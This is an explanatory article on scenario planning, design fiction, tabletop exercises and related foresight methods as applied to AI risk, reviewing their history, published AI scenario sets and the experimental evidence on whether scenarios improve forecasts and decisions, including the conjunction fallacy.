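# Scenario-based and speculative methods in AI risk assessment

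## What are scenario-based and speculative methods, and why are they used for AI?

Scenario-based and speculative methods are ways of studying the future by inventing events and reasoning about them in detail. Military analysts and oil companies used them decades before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and research groups now use them to ask what advanced AI systems might do, who might misuse them, and how well existing institutions would cope.

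A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. This definition is broad because people who use the word have never agreed on a narrower one. *Defining scenario* (2018) repeats a 1991 complaint that few techniques in futures studies have "given rise to so much confusion", and cites five later works with similar complaints.

The clearest difference between the methods is what the participants do. In scenario planning, they build several contrasting scenarios and test a plan against each one. For example, a rule that makes AI developers report accidents may work well in a future where five companies build all the leading systems and badly in one where anybody can download them. The Futures Wheel is a smaller exercise of the same kind. A group starts from a single change, asks what happens next, and repeats the question for each answer over several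 rounds.

Other participants read or write fiction. Design fiction means stories or mock products from an imagined future, which designers make to provoke discussion of a technology. For *Generative AI and News Consumption*, Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues (2025) wrote six such stories about news apps. In one, a television detects a second person entering the room, blends the couple's news preferences, and shows an artificial presenter whose face and voice please them both. Experts in journalism, media and technology then discussed the stories. One of their worries was that such apps would detach people from any shared understanding of events. Workshops with researchers had supplied 20 of the ideas behind the stories, and the lead author spent a week adding the other 23, over half of the total.

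In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator guides people through an invented crisis while they play the officials or executives who would have to respond. RAND, an American research organisation, has run such exercises about AI. An organisational red team attacks its own organisation's plan or assumptions. (AI companies also use "red teaming" to mean testing a model for harmful outputs, which is a different activity.) In a premortem, a group assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. A narrative scenario is a single long story about the future, with dated events, published for others to read and check. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, from 2025.

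Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose a related experimental method, which puts present-day participants into controlled simulations of a future technology and measures what they do. Their Moral Machine experiment collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They acknowledge that such experiments are harder to generalise from than ordinary ones, because the results are meant to apply to a world that does not exist yet and may never exist. All scenario-based and speculative methods share this difficulty, and most of the others lack even a controlled comparison.

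### Origins

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s, in military and strategic studies at RAND. RAND's own history dates its early work on scenario analysis, and on the Delphi method of consulting experts in successive rounds, to the late 1950s and 1960s. Kahn often studied nuclear war, which had almost no historical cases. His *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), adapted from a book about the year 2000, lists seven uses. For instance, scenarios call attention to a larger range of possibilities, force analysts to deal with details they could skip in abstract discussion, and can serve as artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. Kahn conceded that they "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on".

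Critics told Kahn that scenarios could stray dangerously far from reality. Kahn replied that scenarios are not predictions, and that critics should object to particular unrealistic scenarios rather than to the method. His reply is partly fair, but if only individual scenarios can be at fault, and none of them is a prediction, it is not clear what evidence could count against the method.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's approach and helped turn it into a corporate routine. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early trial in France that produced four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios were little use because combining obvious uncertainties gave managers "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. Shell tried the technique more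 widely from 1971, and planners showed top management a fuller set of four scenarios. These were coherent and wide-ranging, but managers could not use them to make decisions.

Wack's remedy was to separate what was uncertain from what had in effect already happened. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, one can confidently predict a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. Shell's planners looked for similarly predictable developments in oil by studying what each producing country would want to do as its reserves ran down. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, trace much of the scenario literature to Shell's practitioners. They review a school they call Intuitive Logics and distinguish it from a French school, La Prospective, and from Probabilistic Modified Trends, which starts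 from statistical trends and estimates how likely particular events are to change them.

Design fiction came later and has separate origins. Kiskola and colleagues credit the novelist Bruce Sterling with introducing it in a 2005 book and Julian Bleecker with refining it in 2009. Bleecker's essay *Design Fiction* (Near Future Laboratory, 2009) defines the practice as "making things that tell stories". He wanted playful and peculiar alternatives to futures in which every gadget is simply faster and cheaper, rather than a way to test a company's plans.

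### Why AI invites these methods

People usually estimate the chance of an event by starting with its base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance that a house will burn down by counting houses and fires. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, points out that many of the most serious questions about AI have no comparable past cases. Humanity has never been through a transition to transformative AI, so nobody can say what share of such transitions ended badly.

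The gap also makes it hard to know which forecasters to trust. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for a catastrophe that could happen only once. A forecaster may have an excellent record on elections, but how far that record applies to such a catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

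Convergence Analysis offers some evidence that AI is hard to forecast, even on questions whose outcomes are now known. One review found that forecasters in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, rated forecasters' performance more favorably but also found that such questions tend to be harder than most. In a longer tournament on existential risks, forecasters with strong track records and subject experts argued for months over the chance of extinction from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

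AI does have some usable history. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) holds that scenarios suit "deep uncertainty", which more data and calculation cannot resolve. But it also reports that the length of software task leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. People can extrapolate this trend and check the result, but it cannot show how often systems of a given ability lead to disaster. Kahn's invented case histories cannot show this either. Imagining ten AI-assisted attacks on a power grid may teach an official a good deal about power grids, but it provides no data on how often such attacks happen.

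A separate argument concerns timing. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI and pairs it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

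Rahwan and colleagues see two ways out of the dilemma. Regulators can keep their rules flexible enough to follow events, or researchers can use methods such as scenarios to work out early which futures a technology might bring. Collingridge's own view was closer to the first. Genus and Stirling list the strategies he recommended, such as keeping options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and most of them are meant to make mistakes easy to reverse. The dilemma alone is therefore at least as good a reason to make reversible decisions as to imagine futures. The case for scenarios is stronger when a step cannot be undone and must be anticipated, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy).

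### Building a scenario set

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has documented its procedure in unusual detail. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios of the transition to advanced AI, developed from August 2024 to April 2025.

The team first listed 25 parameters, features of the world that could change high-stakes decisions about AI. It then cut the list to nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash because it acts mainly through other parameters, and it dropped job losses because they follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold.

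| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps, of kinds common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards suffice to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
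| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even where humans can no longer judge the output |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | The public can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
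| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win an AI race |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most advanced models |

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations, too many to write a scenario for each. The number grows quickly with finer distinctions, and Convergence Analysis describes another project whose 14 parameters yielded more than 15 million. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed its set by examining parameters in pairs and triplets and discarding combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it rejected an arms race without automated AI research. This removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other seven questions could be answered in any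 way. The Centre reasoned that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without research-driven exponential gains. That may be right, but governments have also raced because they expected an advantage, and a team that thought they would do so with AI would have ended up with a different set.

The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This choice is reasonable for testing policy, but it means that the share of scenarios that end badly can't be used to estimate how likely a bad ending is.

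The team then grouped the surviving combinations into about ten archetypes, asking each time whether changing one more parameter would alter the decisions at stake or only background details. It drafted each story year by year and asked 20 experts from academia, civil society and government to comment on the drafts, excluding people with direct ties to industry. In the early drafts, an AI arms race led to acute conflict, but some experts argued for a long, tense stand-off instead, so the team wrote both endings.

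The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, organized by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. In "Plateau", progress slows through 2026, and a fictional company stakes everything on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI ends up modestly useful, with its benefits widely shared. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases the weights of a comparable model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. *The future of AI* also graphs computing power and research automation for each story. Those figures come largely from the stories themselves, so they illustrate the scenarios but are not independent evidence for them.

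The UK Government Office for Science developed its scenarios in much the same way. In 2023, it started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysis cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update kept the method and broadly the same uncertainties, but separated job losses from how widely people use AI, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. The office leaves UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials can add a policy and see how it fares. Neither organisation assigns likelihoods to its scenarios.

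Wack might have seen much of this as the kind of exercise that failed at Shell, where scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties. He also looked for predetermined elements, the future consequences of events that have already happened. The closest either set of scenarios comes to these is a few claims that hold across all its futures. For example, the Centre for Future Generations argues that no business-as-usual scenario remains, because existing AI systems are already enough to change work and culture.

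### What "working" could mean

People who say that a scenario exercise worked may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

They may mean that participants noticed more kinds of risk. A researcher can test this fairly easily by comparing the lists that groups produce with and without the method, though a longer list is not always better. Or they may mean that participants gave more accurate probabilities, which can only be tested with numerical forecasts and known outcomes. Scenario sets without likelihoods, like the two just described, can't be tested this way. A method may also help participants notice more risks while making their probabilities less accurate, since a group that has just imagined a dozen new disasters may well become worse at judging how likely disaster is.

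It is harder to show that scenarios lead to better decisions, because the outcome of a choice doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible. Scenarios can improve understanding without changing decisions. Wack found Shell's early scenarios useful for insight into the oil system but "not effective planning devices".

The remaining meaning is better preparation, so that people respond faster or more competently when something happens, whether or not they thought it likely. Shell is famous for this kind of success. According to Wack, scenarios had prepared its managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. A forecaster with the same knowledge might have scored poorly if required to name the year, and Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. But Wack ran the planning unit credited with the success, and Wright and colleagues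 warn that anecdotes of this kind are insufficient evidence that a method works in general. There is no way to observe how Shell would have handled the crisis without scenarios, and companies that used them and did badly have had little reason to publish their results.

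## Does working with scenarios improve forecasts and decisions?

The most rigorous test of scenarios as a forecasting aid comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Five university-based groups competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe experiments within their own group's entry. They randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training, so that no kind would look better just because keener or cleverer people had chosen it.

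### A randomised test of scenario training

In the first year, 1,593 people received scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, entertain more possibilities and use decision trees, which split the future into branches. Probability training taught them to start from base rates, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues also had some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some work in teams of up to 25.

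The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and therefore a 10% chance of not happening, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question with 50% always scores 0.5, which is a useful baseline for the figures below. Because the gaps are squared, confident mistakes worsen the score heavily, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

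Scenario training improved forecasts compared with no training, by a margin well beyond chance. Probability training improved them more. If the two modules had been equally good, a gap between them that large would have occurred less than 3% of the time. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
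|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
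| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in a question's first week, when it improved scores by 0.03 to 0.06. In the middle weeks it made almost no difference, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams without any. Perhaps imagining possibilities helps most while there is little news. The gaps are small, though, and forecasters chose which questions to answer, so this pattern is only suggestive. Teamwork had a larger effect by the last week, when untrained teams averaged 0.22, well ahead of trained people working alone.

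Training also improved calibration. Every group was overconfident on average, but the untrained forecasters were more so. Mellers and colleagues checked whether training had improved scores only by leading people to forecast later or update more often, rather than by improving their reasoning. Both modules still helped after the researchers adjusted for timing and update frequency.

It is harder to say which part of the scenario module produced the result. Besides having people imagine futures, the module warned them against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The last warning is important because people tend to judge an event more probable when its possible forms are spelled out (the unpacking effect). Philip Tetlock, one of the experiment's designers, had encountered this problem in earlier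 work with scenarios. The result supports scenario exercises that include these safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence for workshops in which people only imagine disasters.

Training did not help forecasters anticipate one surprise in the tournament. In September 2011 they were asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single surprise doesn't discredit their method, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But forecasters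 who are accurate on average can still be badly wrong about an important event.

Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Some of the benefit may well carry over to short-term questions about AI, such as whether a legislature will pass a particular bill by June. Nobody has shown that it carries over to questions about AI in 2040, where forecasters have no series of scored predictions to learn from.

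### What later years added

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers the training across all four years of the tournament. Its first-year analysis includes 384 forecasters who each answered more than 30 questions. In this smaller sample, scenario and probability training both lowered the average Brier score from 0.42 to 0.38, an improvement of about 10%. Each trained group had fewer than 120 people, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest difference between them. Even so, the evidence that scenario training beats no training is stronger than the evidence that it is worse than probability training.

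The two papers describe the second year differently. Mellers and colleagues report that they kept only the probability-training and no-training groups, and randomly reassigned people who had taken the scenario module to one or the other. Chang and colleagues, who include Mellers and Tetlock, write that the second-year module combined the scenario and probability material. Either way, scenario training was a separate treatment for only one year. The training used from the second year on improved scores by 12% that year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth, but nobody can tell how much of this came from scenarios.

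Chang and colleagues gathered some evidence about which parts of the training helped. By the fourth year the module taught ten principles, and trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which ones they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases, had an average error score of 0.17, much lower than the rest. Forecasts that used "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to scenario thinking, averaged 0.40 and were not reliably better or worse than others once the analysis controlled for the remaining principles. However, forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and they probably used comparison classes more when a question had obvious precedents, which may also have made it easier to forecast. The finding is still awkward for AI forecasting, because the principle with the best record cannot be applied to many questions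 about advanced AI.

### Students' confidence and coherence

Forecasting scores do not measure whether scenarios change people's decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found three papers, all with students as subjects (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

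*Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), by the management scholar Paul Schoemaker, is the best-known study and reports four experiments. Two of them asked MBA students for confidence ranges, such as a range of 10% to 14% that a company's market share next year would almost certainly fall within. Other quantities included profit margins and the number of medals won at a forthcoming Olympics. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, meaning they were less sure of their forecasts. This is probably an improvement, since people tend to make such ranges too narrow. But ranges can also be too wide, and one has to compare many of a person's ranges with the true figures to know which error that person is making.

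The other two experiments tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another. A common inconsistency is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts. For example, someone might give a 10% chance to a recession next year but a 15% chance to one set off by a war. Schoemaker concluded that scenario planning appears to work by using one set of biases, such as this fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. A vivid story makes an extreme future seem more likely than it should, so people who had dismissed it widen their ranges to include it.

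If Schoemaker is right, scenarios correct overconfidence but could worsen the judgment of people who are not overconfident. An official who already gives a reasonable probability to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid may overestimate it after reading a gripping account of one.

There is little evidence for this mechanism. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues point out that Schoemaker did not assign subjects to groups at random, and that Olympic medals have little to do with the subjects' future work as managers. They also report failing to reproduce the findings in a similar experiment. After Schoemaker published a response, Derbyshire and his co-authors agreed that the 1993 paper had never directly tested the conjunction-fallacy explanation, which was an interpretation of the results. They had since tested it in a controlled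 experiment that was then under review.

A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, which Phadnis and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because only the 1996 experiment had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about the quantities they were estimating. The tasks may also explain the difference. People who compare several futures for a business they know may notice how much they had overlooked, but people who read a plausible story about an unfamiliar subject may simply believe it.

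Meissner and Wulf (2013) came closer to testing decisions. They randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario use reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality, but only by the students' own rating, and people who have spent hours on an exercise have reason to think it helped.

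### Experts' judgements of real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied how working with scenarios affects experts' judgements about real decisions. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The agencies invited people whose knowledge they needed, such as owners of freight companies, transport executives at large firms and government planners, and told them their judgements would inform the agencies' plans.

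A few days before the workshop, each expert answered a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how confident they were in each answer. The researchers sent each expert one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation. At the workshop, experts with the same scenario watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for the region. Each expert then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their results, discussed which investments would be worthwhile in all the scenarios, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

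Working through several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At a state transport department, 46% of judgements were "highly certain" both before and after the workshop. At an ocean port, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. These results match neither Schoemaker's nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

Although these averages were stable, the experts changed 55% of their answers at the transport department and 69% at the port. Not all of these changes can be credited to the workshops. People who answer the same questions twice a few days apart will change some answers anyway, and there was no control group to show how many, because the agencies needed every expert's considered view. The port also used a finer confidence scale, on which small shifts are easier to register.

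The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, Phadnis and colleagues looked at the answers experts changed after working with a single scenario. When an investment had proved useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for investments in general. When it had proved wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% in general. So the experts' advice on what the agency should build moved towards what suited the scenario they happened to receive.

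The brochures were assigned at random, so experts given a different one would have tended to change their opinions in a different direction, with no new evidence about which future was coming. The change can still be called learning, since the scenario may have brought out strengths and weaknesses that the experts had missed. The analysis is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions shifted had themselves cast the votes that classed an investment as useful. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any exercise built around a single scenario, including long published stories about AI. A reader of one detailed scenario may judge policies by how well they would work in that future.

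Experts who were already certain changed their minds less. At both agencies they altered about 36% of the judgements they had held with the greatest confidence, compared with overall rates of 56% and 71% after a single scenario. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap is an artefact, because someone who already supports a project with complete certainty can't become more favourable to it. If the rest of the gap is real, scenarios have the least influence on the people whose confidence most needs testing.

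The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide on projects later.

Experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after considering several scenarios. The share for a more flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, and the share for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%, though this last change could more easily be due to chance. The statistical tests treat the 351 answers as independent, but they came from only 27 people, and each person's answers are probably similar to one another, so the tests understate the uncertainty.

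This is the clearest sign in these studies that scenarios can change the kind of decision people make. It bears on AI policy because the freight experts did much what the UK Government Office for Science wants officials to do with its AI scenarios. If the result carries over, those officials would come to prefer measures they can adjust or reverse, much as Collingridge advised. It is unclear whether that would be an improvement. Flexibility takes time and sometimes costs money, and the freight experts may have been right to want projects built at once, given the poor state of American infrastructure. The planning horizon was 30 years, so nobody can yet check whether flexibility was the better choice.

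### Small changes in the briefing

The freight experts all received carefully prepared scenarios, but in most exercises the participants write their own from background material that someone else has chosen. In a doctoral thesis, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) tested how much that material influences them.

Crawford wrote high-threat and low-threat versions of short descriptions of organisations, including a local zoo and a confectionery company. Volunteers in several countries then worked on stages of the Intuitive Logics method of scenario planning. Crawford measured how creatively they thought, how they linked causes and effects, and how they rated the impact and predictability of events. The results suggest that very small changes in the information people receive can bias several of these kinds of thinking.

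Crawford lists the lack of control conditions among the thesis's limitations. Because no group read the same descriptions without doing scenario work, the experiments cannot show whether the method strengthens or weakens such biases. They are, however, evidence against the idea that scenario planning makes people immune to them. If one AI workshop opens with a page about cyberattacks and another with a page about drug discovery, the two groups will probably produce different scenarios, even if they follow the same steps.

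Crawford also interviewed three people who had done scenario planning at work. All three thought it had been valuable to their organisations, mainly because colleagues shared information. Yet one organisation was trying to save itself, and the interviewee later left because the organisation was so chaotic. Another kept finding that its earlier projections were "never far off", which does not suggest that scenarios had changed anyone's thinking. None of the interviewees could report how good the resulting strategies were. Three interviews prove little, but they illustrate why participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an exercise worked, even though it is the easiest evidence for organisers to collect.

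### The dispute over experiments

Studies like these are rare. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 variations on eight categories of scenario technique. Derbyshire and colleagues complain that researchers have tested few of them. Crawford cites a review of publications from 1995 to 2016 that found 17 peer-reviewed articles using surveys and statistical analysis, about 7% of the scholarship. The rest of the field relies heavily on case studies, often by people who took part.

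Some researchers think this is appropriate. Henry Mintzberg, a management theorist, argued in 1977 that strategy responds to a complex and changing environment, and that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how an organisation behaves. A related objection is that scenario planning may work through the combination of many steps, a particular group of people and the politics of a particular company. An experiment that isolates one of these may then find no effect, even if the whole process has a large one.

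Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex in this way, but reply that researchers can study the parts of a process without denying that the whole may do more than the parts do separately. For example, doctors might expect a drug and social support to treat an illness better together than either would alone, but they would still test each separately and then test the two together.

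They also give an example from management research. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) used company archives to study why successful firms cling to old strategies after their industry changes. They then ran a randomised experiment that gave everyone the same task but showed some participants records of good past performance and others records of bad performance. Those who saw good records were slower to change course. The archives suggested how this happened in real companies, and the experiment confirmed one cause.

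This reply seems right, and it could go further. If scenario planning depends so heavily on context that no experiment can detect its effects, then a case study of one company can't establish them either, let alone show that another company should expect the same. Mintzberg's objection limits what a short experiment can show about years of work at Shell, but it isn't evidence that the work did any good.

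The reply also has a weakness. Derbyshire and colleagues do not expect experiments to reproduce earlier results exactly, because every scenario exercise differs, and they prefer to test the same idea in varied settings. A failure to find the effect then need not refute the original claim, since the different setting may explain it. Yet they count their own failed replication and the freight study as evidence against Schoemaker's explanation. They can hold both positions only if repeated failures across different settings eventually undermine the claim that the effect is general. There have been far too few experiments to reach that point.

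They also describe a better test, in which researchers would run an experiment on people doing a scenario exercise in a real company, then repeat it in several others to see whether the same effect appears. The researchers would measure changes in individuals' thinking, because a firm's strategy will not change unless somebody's mind changes first. The main obstacle is keeping a comparison group separate, since managers who took part would soon influence colleagues who had not. AI policy may offer an easier setting, because many governments face similar choices at the same time. A training programme could give scenario work to officials from half of the participating ministries and an ordinary briefing to the rest, then ask all of them to assess the same proposals.

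### Evidence from organisations

Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher return on capital and higher profitability. They also note that the causation could be reversed, because strong firms may be more likely to adopt scenario planning. Profitable companies can pay for a planning team, which struggling ones may cut first. Good management could also lead to both higher profits and scenario planning, so the correlation does not show that the planning improves performance.

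Some leading advocates of scenario planning now make more modest claims for it. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write that scenario planning by itself is seldom enough to help a company manage change in time. Schoemaker has founded a scenario-planning company, so this admission goes against his own interest.

Their first example is Shell, where, in their account, a small group of central planners in London produced scenarios around 1970. One of these anticipated the tripling of oil prices, but the company ignored them because the planners had not involved enough top leaders. Only later scenarios, which senior managers felt they owned, had a deep effect, though these were perhaps less farsighted. This account is less flattering than the usual story, in which scenarios prepared Shell for the 1973 crisis. It also implies that Shell's most accurate scenarios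 were not its most influential, although people often treat accuracy and influence as the same kind of success.

Schoemaker and Phadnis describe two more recent failures. Managers at a large American transport company enjoyed building scenarios about electric lorries but did not want to present them to top executives. "We are trained to argue our case with evidence and data," one engineer explained. At a city water utility, operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios that planners gave them, and ten years later few people wanted to repeat the exercise. A government unit that writes AI scenarios for other departments could easily get the same reception.

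One proposal is to combine scenarios with five other things: adaptive strategies, monitoring of outside events, organisational agility, skilled decision-making and strong leadership. The main success cited for this approach is a chemical producer, given the pseudonym Alchemy, that used scenarios to plan its Asian supply chain around 2011. By mid-2014 it was making steady progress on projects that suited most of its scenarios and suspending those that suited only one. The advice is sensible, but it makes the method harder to assess, because a company with the other five strengths would probably cope well with surprises even without scenarios.

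They also cite the freight workshops as a case in which scenarios led experts away from committing immediately to large projects and towards flexible approaches. The original figures show a smaller shift, since half of the experts' choices were still for the least flexible strategy.

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write of scenario planning's "proven advantages" in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, their introduction to a special journal issue, but none of the four articles they present includes a controlled test of the method. One of the articles, by Wade and colleagues, examined public reports from 24 large Australian companies in sectors exposed to climate change. Many of the companies treated climate scenarios as a box-ticking exercise for disclosure, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment or risk management.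 Companies also chose such different assumptions that investors could not easily compare them, and they had room to choose scenarios that made them look good. Requiring AI developers to publish scenarios could lead to the same problems.

Another article describes a scenario exercise at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. The leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, largely because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. They wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. Over time, however, the centre adopted much of the partnership idea.

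The article, co-written by someone who has worked at NASA for more than three decades, credits the scenario process with giving the centre the idea of seeking partners. That may be right, but commercial spaceflight was growing throughout those years, and the centre would have had strong reasons to seek partners even without the scenarios.

Chermack and colleagues acknowledge that scenario quality varies widely and that no standard criteria exist for judging it, and they ask for better ways to measure how scenarios affect people's thinking. The lack of criteria weakens both the practice of the method and the case for it. When an exercise fails, its defenders can blame poor scenarios, much as Kahn did, unless people have agreed beforehand on what makes a scenario good.

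## How do detailed stories distort judgements of probability?

Schoemaker's explanation relied on the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly without any interest in scenario planning. The evidence that people commit the fallacy is much stronger than the evidence that using it in scenarios is helpful.

### The conjunction rule

The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every possible future with both a war and a recession is a future with a recession, and there are other futures with a recession but no war. The rule also follows from P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), because multiplying P(A) by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase it. It holds whether or not one event causes the other. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one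 of them.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasts break the rule. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second event is just one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the first event and 3.1% for the second.

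Three months later, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave a 0.14% chance to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance to the same suspension combined with a Russian invasion of Poland. Participants gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own, and a 0.36% chance when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already has prices in mind.

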